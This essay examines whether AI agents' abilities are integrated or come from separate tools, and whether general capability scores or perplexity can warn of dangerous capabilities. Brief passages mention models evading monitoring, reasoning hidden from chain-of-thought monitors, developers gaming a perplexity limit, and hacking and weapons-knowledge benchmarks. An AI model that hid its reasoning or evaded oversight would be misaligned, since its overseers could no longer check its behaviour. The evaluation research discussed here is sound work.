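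Kim and colleagues also propose two general rules, neither of which is well established. The first is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. This rule fit 15 of 16 cases on two benchmarks, but the statistical term for the effect was no longer significant after they accounted for having only six benchmarks. The term that remained clearly significant shows only that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do better.

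The second rule is that teams do worse when a task involves many tools, but the statistical result behind it seems to support the opposite. It implies that efficiency, which is highest for single agents, helps less as the number of tools grows. On the office tasks, which had the most tools (16), the debating team without a coordinator scored 66%, slightly better than the single agent. Each benchmark also had a fixed number of tools, so any effect of tools can't be separated from the other differences between the benchmarks.

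### Teammates compared with tools

An agent can use a teammate much as it uses a tool, by sending a request and getting a result back. But a browser gives the agent information it would not otherwise have, while another copy of the same model adds no new knowledge or skills. If a team of copies does better than one copy with the same tools and budget, the improvement has to come from how the agents divide the work and combine the results. This makes teams of copies a simpler case than agents with different tools, where it is hard to separate the effect of having a tool from the effect of using it well.

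If good organization were a general ability, the same kinds of team should do well on every task. Kim and colleagues report that the ranking of designs was very stable across kinds of work, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89, but this is hard to reconcile with their average scores. A single agent was the worst of the five designs for financial analysis and the best for planning, and the full rankings for those two tasks have a tau of −0.4. Teams whose agents worked independently were the worst kind of team on five of the six benchmarks, so some communication usually helps, but the most helpful kind depends on the work.

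The most general advantage seems to come from the model. In the same experiments, models with higher general scores tended to do better in all five designs. The model's effect similarly persists in single agents with different scaffolds, and that result is ambiguous in the same way.

However, a model's ability to cooperate may not show up when it works alone. He and colleagues let agents hand over their right to read messages, so that one agent could collect all the facts and decide. Of six models, only Qwen3.8-27B did this often, in about a third of its runs. The much larger gpt-oss-120b did so in fewer than one in twenty. The option raised the Qwen team's accuracy by 18 points, although the team used about two-thirds of its tokens for coordination.

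In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a smaller model on messages that correctly passed on an agent's facts. The trained agents were no more accurate when working alone, but their team improved by about 18 points on problems that individual agents could already solve. This is good evidence that cooperation can improve without an improvement in individual ability.

The improvement carried over to a second benchmark, but that benchmark also required combining facts that different agents held. He and colleagues also improved teams at planning and at the cooperative card game Hanabi, but they trained a separate copy of the original model for each. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether a model that learns one kind of teamwork gets better at the others.

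## Which tests could tell integration from tool breadth?

Integrated competence and tool breadth can produce the same correlations, but they make different predictions about what happens when someone changes a system or gives it something new to do:

| Test | If competence is integrated | If breadth comes from separate tools and skills |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or replace one tool | The agent partly makes up for the loss with what it has left | Tasks that need the tool fail, and other tasks stay the same |
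| Give every model the same tools | Strong models gain at least as much as weak ones | Differences between models shrink, because the tools do the work |
| Require a new combination of skills | Success is close to that on familiar combinations | Success is much lower than on familiar combinations |
| Supply an unfamiliar tool or domain | The agent improves after a little practice | The agent fails until someone supplies training or a special tool |

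### Take away a tool

Removing one of an agent's tools is a more informative test when the agent has a possible substitute. If an agent's breadth comes from separate tools, removing its browser should lower its success only on tasks that need current information. But even an agent with excellent judgment would do worse on those tasks, because it couldn't open the pages it needs. An agent that loses its spreadsheet but still has a code runner could write a short program to do the sums. Suppose its success on accounting tasks falls from 70% to 60% without the spreadsheet, but to 10% without either tool. The agent made up for 50 of the 60 percentage points it loses when both tools are gone, which suggests that it can reach the same goal by different means.

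Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, ran something close to a replacement test. Language models steered a simulated four-legged robot through eleven navigation tasks, and the researchers replaced the robot's forward view with one from a camera that followed it. The new view helped on tasks where the model had to track its own position and hurt on tasks that depend on the forward view, such as checking whether a turn was complete. Tool breadth predicts this kind of task-specific effect. But Claude Mythos Preview, the best model on these tasks, improved even at checking turns. Its overall score rose by 10.7 points out of 100 with the new camera, while the older Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 3.6, so the better model also coped better with a changed tool.

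Other aids had broad effects. A compass improved navigation for every model. In tasks with a robotic arm, Mythos Preview's success rose from 6% to 32% when it could move a cursor across the camera image to read off distances, while depth maps made little difference. A broad effect like the compass's doesn't show that the model has a shared capacity, because the compass is a separate tool that happens to supply something most of the navigation tasks need.

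An agent that loses a tool may still succeed but need more effort. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, describes removal tests on RoboColiseum, a benchmark for simulated robots. When an agent lost feedback on how far its movements had missed, its success rate fell only from 90% to 80%, but it made more than twice as many planning decisions (35.6 per task instead of 16.7). When GPT-6 Astra lost the record of its earlier steps, it put a block into a box in two of four layouts instead of all four. In both failures it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it. Four layouts are too few to measure the effect of losing the record, but the extra decisions in the first test suggest that evaluators should record effort as well as success.

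ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a much larger effect. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. In the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. In a second scaffold, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the second. Almost every game requires the player to remember what it has tried, so worse memory lowers scores broadly, just as a weaker model would. A broad loss therefore shows that many tasks depend on a shared component, but that component can be in the scaffold rather than the model.

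### Give every model the same tools

Psychologists who want to compare two groups on a test first check for measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same thing in both groups. Researchers could run the same check on models with and without tools. For each test they would estimate

score without tools = a₀ + b₀ × ability + remainder

score with tools = a₁ + b₁ × ability + remainder

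Here b is the test's loading and a is the expected score of a model with average ability, which counts as 0. If b₀ = b₁, the test has metric invariance, and a difference in ability has the same effect on scores in both conditions. If a₀ = a₁ as well, it has scalar invariance, and two models of equal ability should get the same score even if only one has tools. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed specifically for AI, gives a stricter definition by Meredith:

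F(score | ability, condition) = F(score | ability)

F is the distribution of scores. Under this definition, once we know a model's ability, learning whether it had tools should not change our expectations about its score.

Useful tools will almost always violate this, because people add them to raise scores. The change in the loadings is more informative. Take a weak model with an ability of −1 and a strong one with an ability of 1:

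| Condition | Expected score | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 50 + 10 × ability | 40 | 60 |
| A tool that does the work itself | 80 + 2 × ability | 78 | 82 |
| A tool that takes skill to use | 65 + 20 × ability | 45 | 85 |

A calculator might be like the first tool and a browser like the second, so one agent could show both patterns. If competence is integrated, the last row should be common, and the same models should gain most from very different tools. Researchers would have to keep the scores in their original units, because rescaling each condition to a standard deviation of 1 would hide the change. They would also need some tests that the tools don't affect, so that the ability scale stays the same in both conditions.

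When scores are close to the maximum, the differences between them shrink, which can make it look as if a tool did the work itself. Across six reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard scaffold, but from 96.7% to 99.9% in the one with OpenAI's software. That software only preserves the model's own reasoning and does not solve any games. Harder games might have shown larger differences between the settings.

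*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) recommends checking AI tests for invariance across deployment settings and for stable results across tool configurations. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested metric invariance between models, but with a 44-item personality questionnaire instead of an ability test. The models answered as if they were particular people, based on demographic information. In each pair of models, between 16 and 22 items had significantly different loadings. Items can therefore work differently in different models even without tools, so a comparison across tools would have to separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the model.

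### Combine two skills

If an agent succeeds at each of two skills 80% of the time and its failures are independent, it should complete tasks that need both 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Other results have different explanations:

| Success on the combined task | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Above 80% | Each skill helps the other, for example by catching its mistakes |
| Between 64% and 80% | The two skills tend to fail on the same tasks |
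| Between 60% and 64% | The two skills tend to fail on different tasks |
| Below 60% | Connecting the skills causes failures of its own |

The 60% limit comes from adding the failure rates. Each skill fails on 20% of tasks, so together they can cause failure on at most 40%, even if they never fail on the same task. If the agent fails more often than that, it must be losing information between steps, choosing the wrong order or making some other mistake that separate tests of the skills would miss.

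A result above 64% can come from mixed task difficulty as well as from a capacity that both skills share. Suppose half the tasks are easy, so that each skill always succeeds, and half are hard, so that each succeeds 60% of the time. Both skills still average 80%, but the expected success on combined tasks is the average of 100% and 36%, or 68%. Researchers therefore need to compare tasks of similar difficulty. They also need many attempts, because with only 100, a measured rate of 64% is uncertain by about 9 points either way. Reliably distinguishing 64% from 60% would take more than a thousand attempts.

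Comparing new combinations of skills with familiar ones is a better test than comparing either with the success rate expected if the skills were independent. Developers may have trained an agent to search the web and then write a report, but not to search the web and then adjust a microscope. If each skill succeeds 80% of the time alone, the expected rate for either pair is 64%. If the familiar pair reaches that rate but the new pair reaches only 35%, the gap is evidence for tool breadth. The agent would have the skills but need practice to combine them. A small gap, repeated across many unusual pairs, would be good evidence for integration.

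Berman and colleagues came close to this test when they paired language models with MolmoAct, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements of a robotic arm. The language model could accept, change or replace each movement that MolmoAct proposed. On 40 familiar tasks, every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. The researchers then created three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself. Several language models did better than MolmoAct on these, and Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of them.

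Older Claude models accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often on the new tasks, where the proposals were poor, as on the familiar ones, where they were good. Newer models accepted far fewer on the new tasks. Judging when to trust a tool is useful with any tool, so the change is some evidence of a shared capacity in the newer models, although three tasks are very few. However, Mythos Preview overruled too many good proposals on the familiar tasks, and so did worse on them than Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

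### An unfamiliar body

Language models learn mainly from text and images, so controlling a robot is a good test of whether their abilities carry over. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models control of a simulated Unitree G1, which has 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model first practiced in five scenes. It kept only the notes and code it had written, then made one attempt in each of ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

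GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra played every melody correctly on a toy piano, got every sum right on an abacus and fitted every part from a conveyor onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. But together the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

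A single ability could produce these results, even though they look like a collection of separate skills. In the simplest formula from item response theory, a model whose ability is 3 units above a task's difficulty succeeds 95% of the time, and one whose ability is 3 units below succeeds 5% of the time. If laundry is much harder than the piano, every model will do well at the piano and badly at laundry. Models that change places between tasks are better evidence for separate abilities, because a single general score can't explain why a model leads on one set of tasks and trails on another. Astra and Fable 5.2 were nearly tied on Epoch AI's index, yet Astra led by 13.5 points on the robot tasks (71.0 to 57.5, with credit for partial success) and trailed by 17 on Epoch AI's own work.

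How the model controls the robot also matters. In July, Berman and colleagues reported that no model had made the same type of humanoid stand up from the ground even once. They concluded that leading models could not control humanoids without a pretrained policy, a separate network that coordinates the joints. If a ready-made controller handles the robot's balance, perfect walking results are partly due to the controller.

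General models now compete with systems designed for robots, but unevenly. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models hold the first two places in a ranking of robot-control systems. According to 华尔街见闻, the leading language models on RoboColiseum beat specialized systems at following instructions and understanding space, but all four language models lost to one specialized system at handling objects, such as opening doors and pouring. The models' understanding of tasks seems to carry over to robots better than their control of movement.

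Developers may also have trained their models on robotics, so evaluators can't be sure how unfamiliar a task is. Berman and colleagues therefore invented a pinball-like game in which the player uses flippers to keep a ball in the air. On this game and on balancing a pendulum, older and newer Claude models typically did about equally well on their first attempts, but the newer ones improved much more on later attempts, as integrated competence predicts. However, GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a good neural network to play the pinball game, even though it did rather badly with most methods of controlling the simple systems. The ranking of models therefore depended on the method as well as the task.

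ARC-AGI-3 provides stronger evidence of rapid learning, because players have to work out both the rules and the goal of each game. GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's software managing its memory, finished 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median person who completed them. But in these games the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so success in them doesn't guarantee success at less predictable tasks such as laundry.

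### Generality within a single system

The general factor depends on which systems are in the sample. In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues introduced a measure of generality that needs the results of only one system. It starts with ψ(h), the share of tasks at difficulty h that the system completes:

capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. Spread is 0 if the system completes every task up to some difficulty and none above it. Spread grows when the system misses easy tasks and completes hard ones.

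Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One agent completes everything up to 5 and nothing harder. A second completes half the tasks at every level, perhaps because it has tools for half of all subjects. Both have a capability of 5. The first has a spread of 0 and so infinite generality, while the second has a spread of √(50 − 25) = 5 and a generality of 0.2. On letter-series puzzles, two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability by this measure but were less general than most people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for but failed easy ones of other kinds.

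The measure detects the gaps that tool breadth often leaves. But it can't prove integration, because a hundred separate tools that each work perfectly up to difficulty 5 would also have infinite generality. It also needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the same systems' results. The researchers could calculate this for letter series from the length and running time of the shortest suitable program, but nobody has an equally clear measure for market research or loading a dishwasher.

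Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators should measure generality rather than intelligence. They reject two assumptions behind intelligence tests, namely that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence and that one real capacity explains success. In their example, an engineer who wants a robot to play handball, badminton and polo can train it on all three without assuming that "athletic intelligence" exists.

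This is reasonable if the evaluator knows which tasks will matter. But whether the robot could also play tennis depends on what it learned from the other three sports, so predicting performance on a new task still raises the question of a shared capacity. Oddly, under Dhar and colleagues' own version of the spread formula, a system that completes everything up to difficulty 8 would also be less general than one that completes everything up to difficulty 2.

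### Rating what tasks demand

Another approach, ADeLe, begins with the tasks. The ADeLe Team defined 18 scales for what a task can demand, including attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different sciences. A detailed rubric is used to rate each task on every scale. A model's profile shows how its success declines as each demand rises, and a statistical model compares that profile with the demands of a new task. For example, a model that knows chemistry well but can't follow long arguments should fail a chemistry question with simple facts and difficult logic.

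The ADeLe Team tested this on 15 language models. On the accuracy measure that Ge and colleagues used, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1, the predictions averaged 0.82 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 for questions from tasks new to the statistical model. The drop is small, so the scales seem to capture something that carries over to new tasks. Researchers can also use the scales to check what a benchmark tests. In an analysis of 14 benchmarks, the abilities measured matched those the designers meant to measure by at most 40%, and nine benchmarks had no match.

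Unlike factor analysis, this method can show when all current models have an ability or all lack it. The ADeLe Team also considers it inconsistent to believe that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that their abilities are jagged, meaning very uneven. That seems mistaken. If every model is good at law and bad at reading maps, the profile is jagged, but a single factor could still explain the differences between models.

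Researchers could use the scales to compare an agent with and without a tool. If a calculator improved success only on tasks with high quantitative demands, its effect would be narrow. If added memory helped with many demands at once, the result would be harder to interpret, as in ARC-AGI-3. A tool can also change what a task demands. A model without tools must do careful arithmetic to multiply two long numbers, but an agent with a calculator only has to recognize that it should use the calculator. The first version of ADeLe, from March 2025, covers language models. Extending it to agents would require deciding which demands fall on the model and which on the tools.

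### Do tools count as part of a system's ability?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted areas, based on a standard theory of human abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 57%, and both scored 0 on storing new long-term memories.

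Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide weaknesses in memory with "capability contortions". A model that can't form lasting memories can reread a very long text each time, and a model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up with a search tool. They call the result a brittle illusion of generality, because rereading takes a lot of computation and will eventually fail on work that requires weeks of accumulated experience. A search tool lets the model find facts in a database, but it doesn't help the model learn from its own experience.

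Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a simple average still allows strengths to hide weaknesses. The proposed alternative uses a family of averages, where s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores in the ten areas:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Mₚ is the ordinary average when p = 1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives the weakest areas even more influence. In Fourati's data, averaging Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1 lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

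This penalizes imbalance, as non-compensatory models do, but a balanced system need not be integrated. Ten unconnected programs that each scored 100% in a different area would get a perfect result. The score also depends on an arbitrary choice of value to replace scores of 0, which would make some of the averages collapse. Fourati uses one in a million, but using one in a thousand would raise GPT-5's result from 24% to about 29%.

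A decision about one tool could matter far more. Suppose a scaffold lets GPT-5 save and search its own notes, and evaluators count this as memory and give it 30% in that area. The ordinary average would rise only from 58% to 61%, but Fourati's measure would rise from 24% to about 55%.

There is a good case for counting the notes, since employers judge accountants by what they can do with spreadsheets and surveyors by what they can do with instruments. It is also hard to distinguish consistently between a system's own abilities and its aids. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a genuine long-term memory could be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters. If such a module counts, a notebook can't be excluded just for being a separate part, only for doing the job less well. Evaluators can test how well it does the job by giving the agent work that depends on what it learned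 weeks earlier.

Some tools are evidence of a model's ability because the model wrote them itself. When a scaffold let GPT-6 Astra run code, the model wrote its own tools for each ARC-AGI-3 game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added one for combat and another for predicting patrols. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes CaP-Agent0, a robot-control system that saves useful functions from successful runs for later tasks. A system that can make the tools it lacks depends less on what its developers supplied, though it still needs somewhere to run the code.

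ARC Prize treats results from the scaffold with code as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both the standard scaffold and the developer's own memory software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports the higher score, 99.9%. That figure suits customers who will use the model with the same software, but the lower score is more useful for comparing models from different developers under the same conditions. Neither score alone would predict how Astra performs with a third kind of memory.

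## Can a general score warn of dangerous capabilities?

Experiments that separate integrated competence from tool breadth take a lot of work. An easier approach is to track a system's general score and run dangerous-capability evaluations only when the score is high. If one factor drives most performance, a system that is poor at mathematics, programming and reading is unlikely to be good at designing a pathogen. Evaluators could then set a threshold on the general score and skip the dangerous-capability evaluations for every system below it.

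How much testing this would save depends on r, the correlation between general and dangerous scores. Suppose both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a system counts as dangerous if its dangerous score is above 2, as it is for about 2% of systems. For a system with general score g,

expected dangerous score = r × g

standard deviation around that expectation = √(1 − r²)

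If evaluators accept a 1% chance that a system just below the line is dangerous, they have to draw the line here:

| Correlation r | Line on the general score | Systems that still need the full tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 51% |
| 0.67 | 0.4 | 34% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 14% |

A correlation of 0.9 would save evaluators most of the work, and one of 0.5 would save only half. This calculation assumes that new systems resemble those used to estimate the correlation, and that the dangerous-capability score reflects what a system could help someone do.

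### Hazardous knowledge

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured this correlation for safety tests. They calculated a capability score for 26 chat models from the first principal component of twelve ordinary benchmarks. That component explained 71% of their variance. They then correlated the capability score with each safety benchmark, reversing some scales so that a higher number always meant a safer model.

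The main concern was that developers could present ordinary improvements as progress on safety. MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers use to measure alignment with human preferences, correlated at 0.79 with the capability score. The twelve ordinary benchmarks must correlate with that score at about 0.84, so MT-Bench is hardly distinct from them. The same method can give a warning sign when applied to a test of hazardous knowledge. Such a test rates a model as safer if it knows less, so a strongly negative correlation with the capability score would mean that danger grows with general ability.

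The usual test of such knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for four open models that it treats as similarly capable. They scored between 78% and 86% on biology and between 65% and 77% on chemistry. Qwen3-Coder, a programming model, was 3 points behind Llama 4 Maverick on biology but 11 points behind on chemistry, a gap too large to be sampling error. Models with similar general ability can therefore differ noticeably in their knowledge of dangerous chemistry.

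The chemistry scores also seem to have stopped rising. The best result in *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) was 78.2%, for GLM-5.3. Llama 4 Maverick, released in 2025, had already scored 76.5% in the other report. The two reports may have scored answers differently, but general ability improved greatly in between. Perhaps few of the remaining questions separate strong models, or developers have removed hazardous chemistry from their training text.

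Even a perfect correlation between a general score and WMDP would mostly show that scores on one test predict scores on another. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) points out that WMDP measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a procedure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that written biology tests may not predict success in a laboratory.

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Nova Premier did better than Nova Pro, another Amazon model, on all four tests of biology and chemistry, particularly the two on laboratory procedures. Nova Premier also scored higher on cybersecurity knowledge, but it was no better at capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. With only two models, this gap between knowledge and practice could be a quirk of Amazon's training, but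 in a case like this a knowledge score would raise a false alarm about hacking.

### Hacking

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in April 2026, is a better test of the early-warning idea. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a cyber version of the Epoch index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

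A general score would have given much the same warning. On Anthropic's own capability index, its best models had been improving by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead. The interval for the cyber lead easily includes five months, so the jump in hacking ability may have been mostly a jump in general ability. The comparison is rough because the capability trend covers only Anthropic's models, while the cyber trend covers the whole industry.

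The cyber index combines finding a weakness in a program with writing an exploit for it, and a model can be better at one than the other. Most of the fifteen benchmarks test exploit writing, where Mythos Preview was clearly far ahead. Epoch AI considers the evidence on finding weaknesses unclear. In May, reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organizations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the search. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited code library, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

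The startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognize several of the weaknesses Anthropic had showcased. Recognizing a weakness is probably easier than finding it in a large program, but a model with a low general score may still be able to do one important part of an attack.

General scores are also a poor guide to timing if the dangerous ability grows at a changing rate. The UK AI Security Institute estimates the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, then revised the doubling time to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Newer models then exceeded the revised projection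 too.

None of these scores measures whether a model is inclined to cause harm. In *PropensityBench* (2025), models' ratings on a general leaderboard correlated at only about 0.10 with how safely they behaved when dangerous options were available. A general score can warn evaluators about a model's capabilities, but they have to test its inclinations separately.

### The index in Anthropic's system cards

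Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and the tests they ran. Anthropic added a capability index to its safety evaluations with Mythos Preview. According to two pages of notes on that system card, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* and *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and applied it to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's because few benchmarks connect Anthropic's internal results to the public ones.

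Anthropic uses the index mainly to measure how fast its models are improving. It fits a line to the scores of its best models over time and checks whether the scores of later models rise more steeply. A steeper rise is a reason to investigate whether AI has begun to speed up AI research, which could make every other risk arrive sooner. A steeper rise does not show that a model can help someone make a weapon.

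A steeper line can also have an ordinary cause. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI were speeding up research everywhere, we might expect OpenAI's progress to have sped up again. The blogger suspects instead that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

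More fundamentally, the size of a jump doesn't measure how much more dangerous a model has become. When Epoch AI launched its index, it estimated that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of tasks that models could complete. By that estimate, a rise of 15 points is about an eightfold increase in task length, which doesn't measure danger either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the distances between models on the index come largely from the S-shaped curve that its designers chose. Other curves could fit the scores equally well and give different distances.

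That choice affects the order of the models much less. A rule such as "repeat the dangerous-capability tests whenever a model sets a new high score" is therefore better supported than one that depends on the slope.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a much simpler general score. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards required before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Pachocki suggested basing such limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

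Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. A model reads a text that was not in its training data and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token. We take the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next, and average over the n tokens in the text:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Lower is better. These are OpenAI's figures, from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with the typical probability of the right token that each one implies:

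| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | First groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative capabilities, which OpenAI expects |

Pachocki argues that most of the seemingly separate techniques behind AI's different abilities draw on an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. This is close to the hypothesis of integrated competence. If it is right, we should be able to infer a good deal about a system's other abilities from one measure of how well it predicts text.

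In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's results for 13 models and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

But forecasting perplexity does not tell us which abilities a model will have. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki acknowledges a similar problem, the lack of a link to practical evaluations. His list of difficulties also includes comparisons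 between companies, advances outside pretraining and the unknown limit to how low perplexity can go.

### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve but argued that perplexity leaves out too much. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code.

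OpenAI's own models illustrate this. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's index:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost identical perplexities, but their scores are 22 points apart. At the rate of Anthropic's earlier models, that gap is more than a year and a half of progress. A perplexity limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 is more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal perplexity scored 130, 133 and 140.

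Perplexity is still somewhat useful, since GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o, the other model in the table without reasoning training. Kaplan concludes that perplexity gives a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. This seriously limits its use as an early warning. A model with low perplexity is probably strong enough to need testing, but high perplexity doesn't show that evaluators can safely skip the tests.

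Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that a limit on perplexity alone would also give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Larsen and colleagues add that a developer could game the measure. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of 0 has infinite perplexity on any test text containing a Z, however capable it is otherwise. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit as one part of a larger agreement.

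According to Faisal, Kaplan would instead track the finished model's score on a capability index, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes similar public reporting on AI-led research and oversight of agents. These would be better measures of pace, but a company could report all of them without learning whether its model can help a novice grow a virus.

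### Can perplexity register gains from tools?

Perplexity can't measure gains from tools, because it is calculated from the probabilities the pretrained model assigns to a fixed text. Adding a browser, a code runner or a better memory doesn't change those probabilities. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory software than with the standard scaffold, but its perplexity was the same.

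Even written reasoning makes no difference to perplexity, according to overfeed.news. Perplexity does seem to track how much a model can do without writing its reasoning down. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that the two are strongly correlated. That ability matters for safety because monitors can't read unwritten reasoning, but it is only part of what an agent needs.

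Researchers could calculate perplexity for a whole agent, but the result would mean little. OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase. An agent with access to that codebase could copy the next line from the file, which would lower its perplexity almost to the minimum without making the agent any better at programming.

Perplexity may still indirectly help predict how well agents work, if better prediction makes a model better at choosing and using tools. But it won't reflect improvements in the tools themselves, which matter most under tool breadth.

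Perplexity is also an average, so it can hide a large improvement in a small subject. Suppose virology makes up 0.1% of a test text, and a model's log-perplexity on that part falls from 1.0 to 0.5. The overall log-perplexity falls by only 0.0005, about as much as OpenAI's models now improve in a day. OpenAI's actual test text is code, so an improvement in virology would show up only if it also made the model better at predicting programs.

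### One outlier is enough

A capability index avoids some of these problems, because evaluators can run its benchmarks with tools. But it is also an average, and a high correlation across many systems doesn't rule out an exception. For example, the general and dangerous scores of 100 systems might correlate at 0.9. If someone then gives one average system a special tool that raises its dangerous score from 0 to 4, twice the level that counts as dangerous, the correlation falls only to 0.84. A researcher who saw that figure would probably conclude that the general score was a good warning, although it would have missed the most dangerous system in the sample.

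Small risks also add up across systems. If the threshold is set at a 1% chance of danger, fifty independent systems just below it have about a 40% chance of including at least one that is dangerous. A company deciding whether to release one model might accept a 1% risk, but a government concerned about every model on the market has to consider the combined risk.

The risk is probably higher than the bell curve implies, because some exceptions are deliberate. Someone planning a cyberattack will look for the best tools and training for that attack and has no reason to improve the system's skill in law or chemistry. So the general pattern is least likely to hold for the systems that evaluators most need to catch.

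Epoch AI's separate indexes can help find such systems. They use the same scale as the general index, so a system with a general score of 140 and a cyber score of 155 is as good at hacking as we would expect from a system with a general score of 155. But calculating the cyber score requires results between 5% and 95% on at least two cybersecurity benchmarks, so evaluators can find these systems only by running the tests that the general score was meant to replace.

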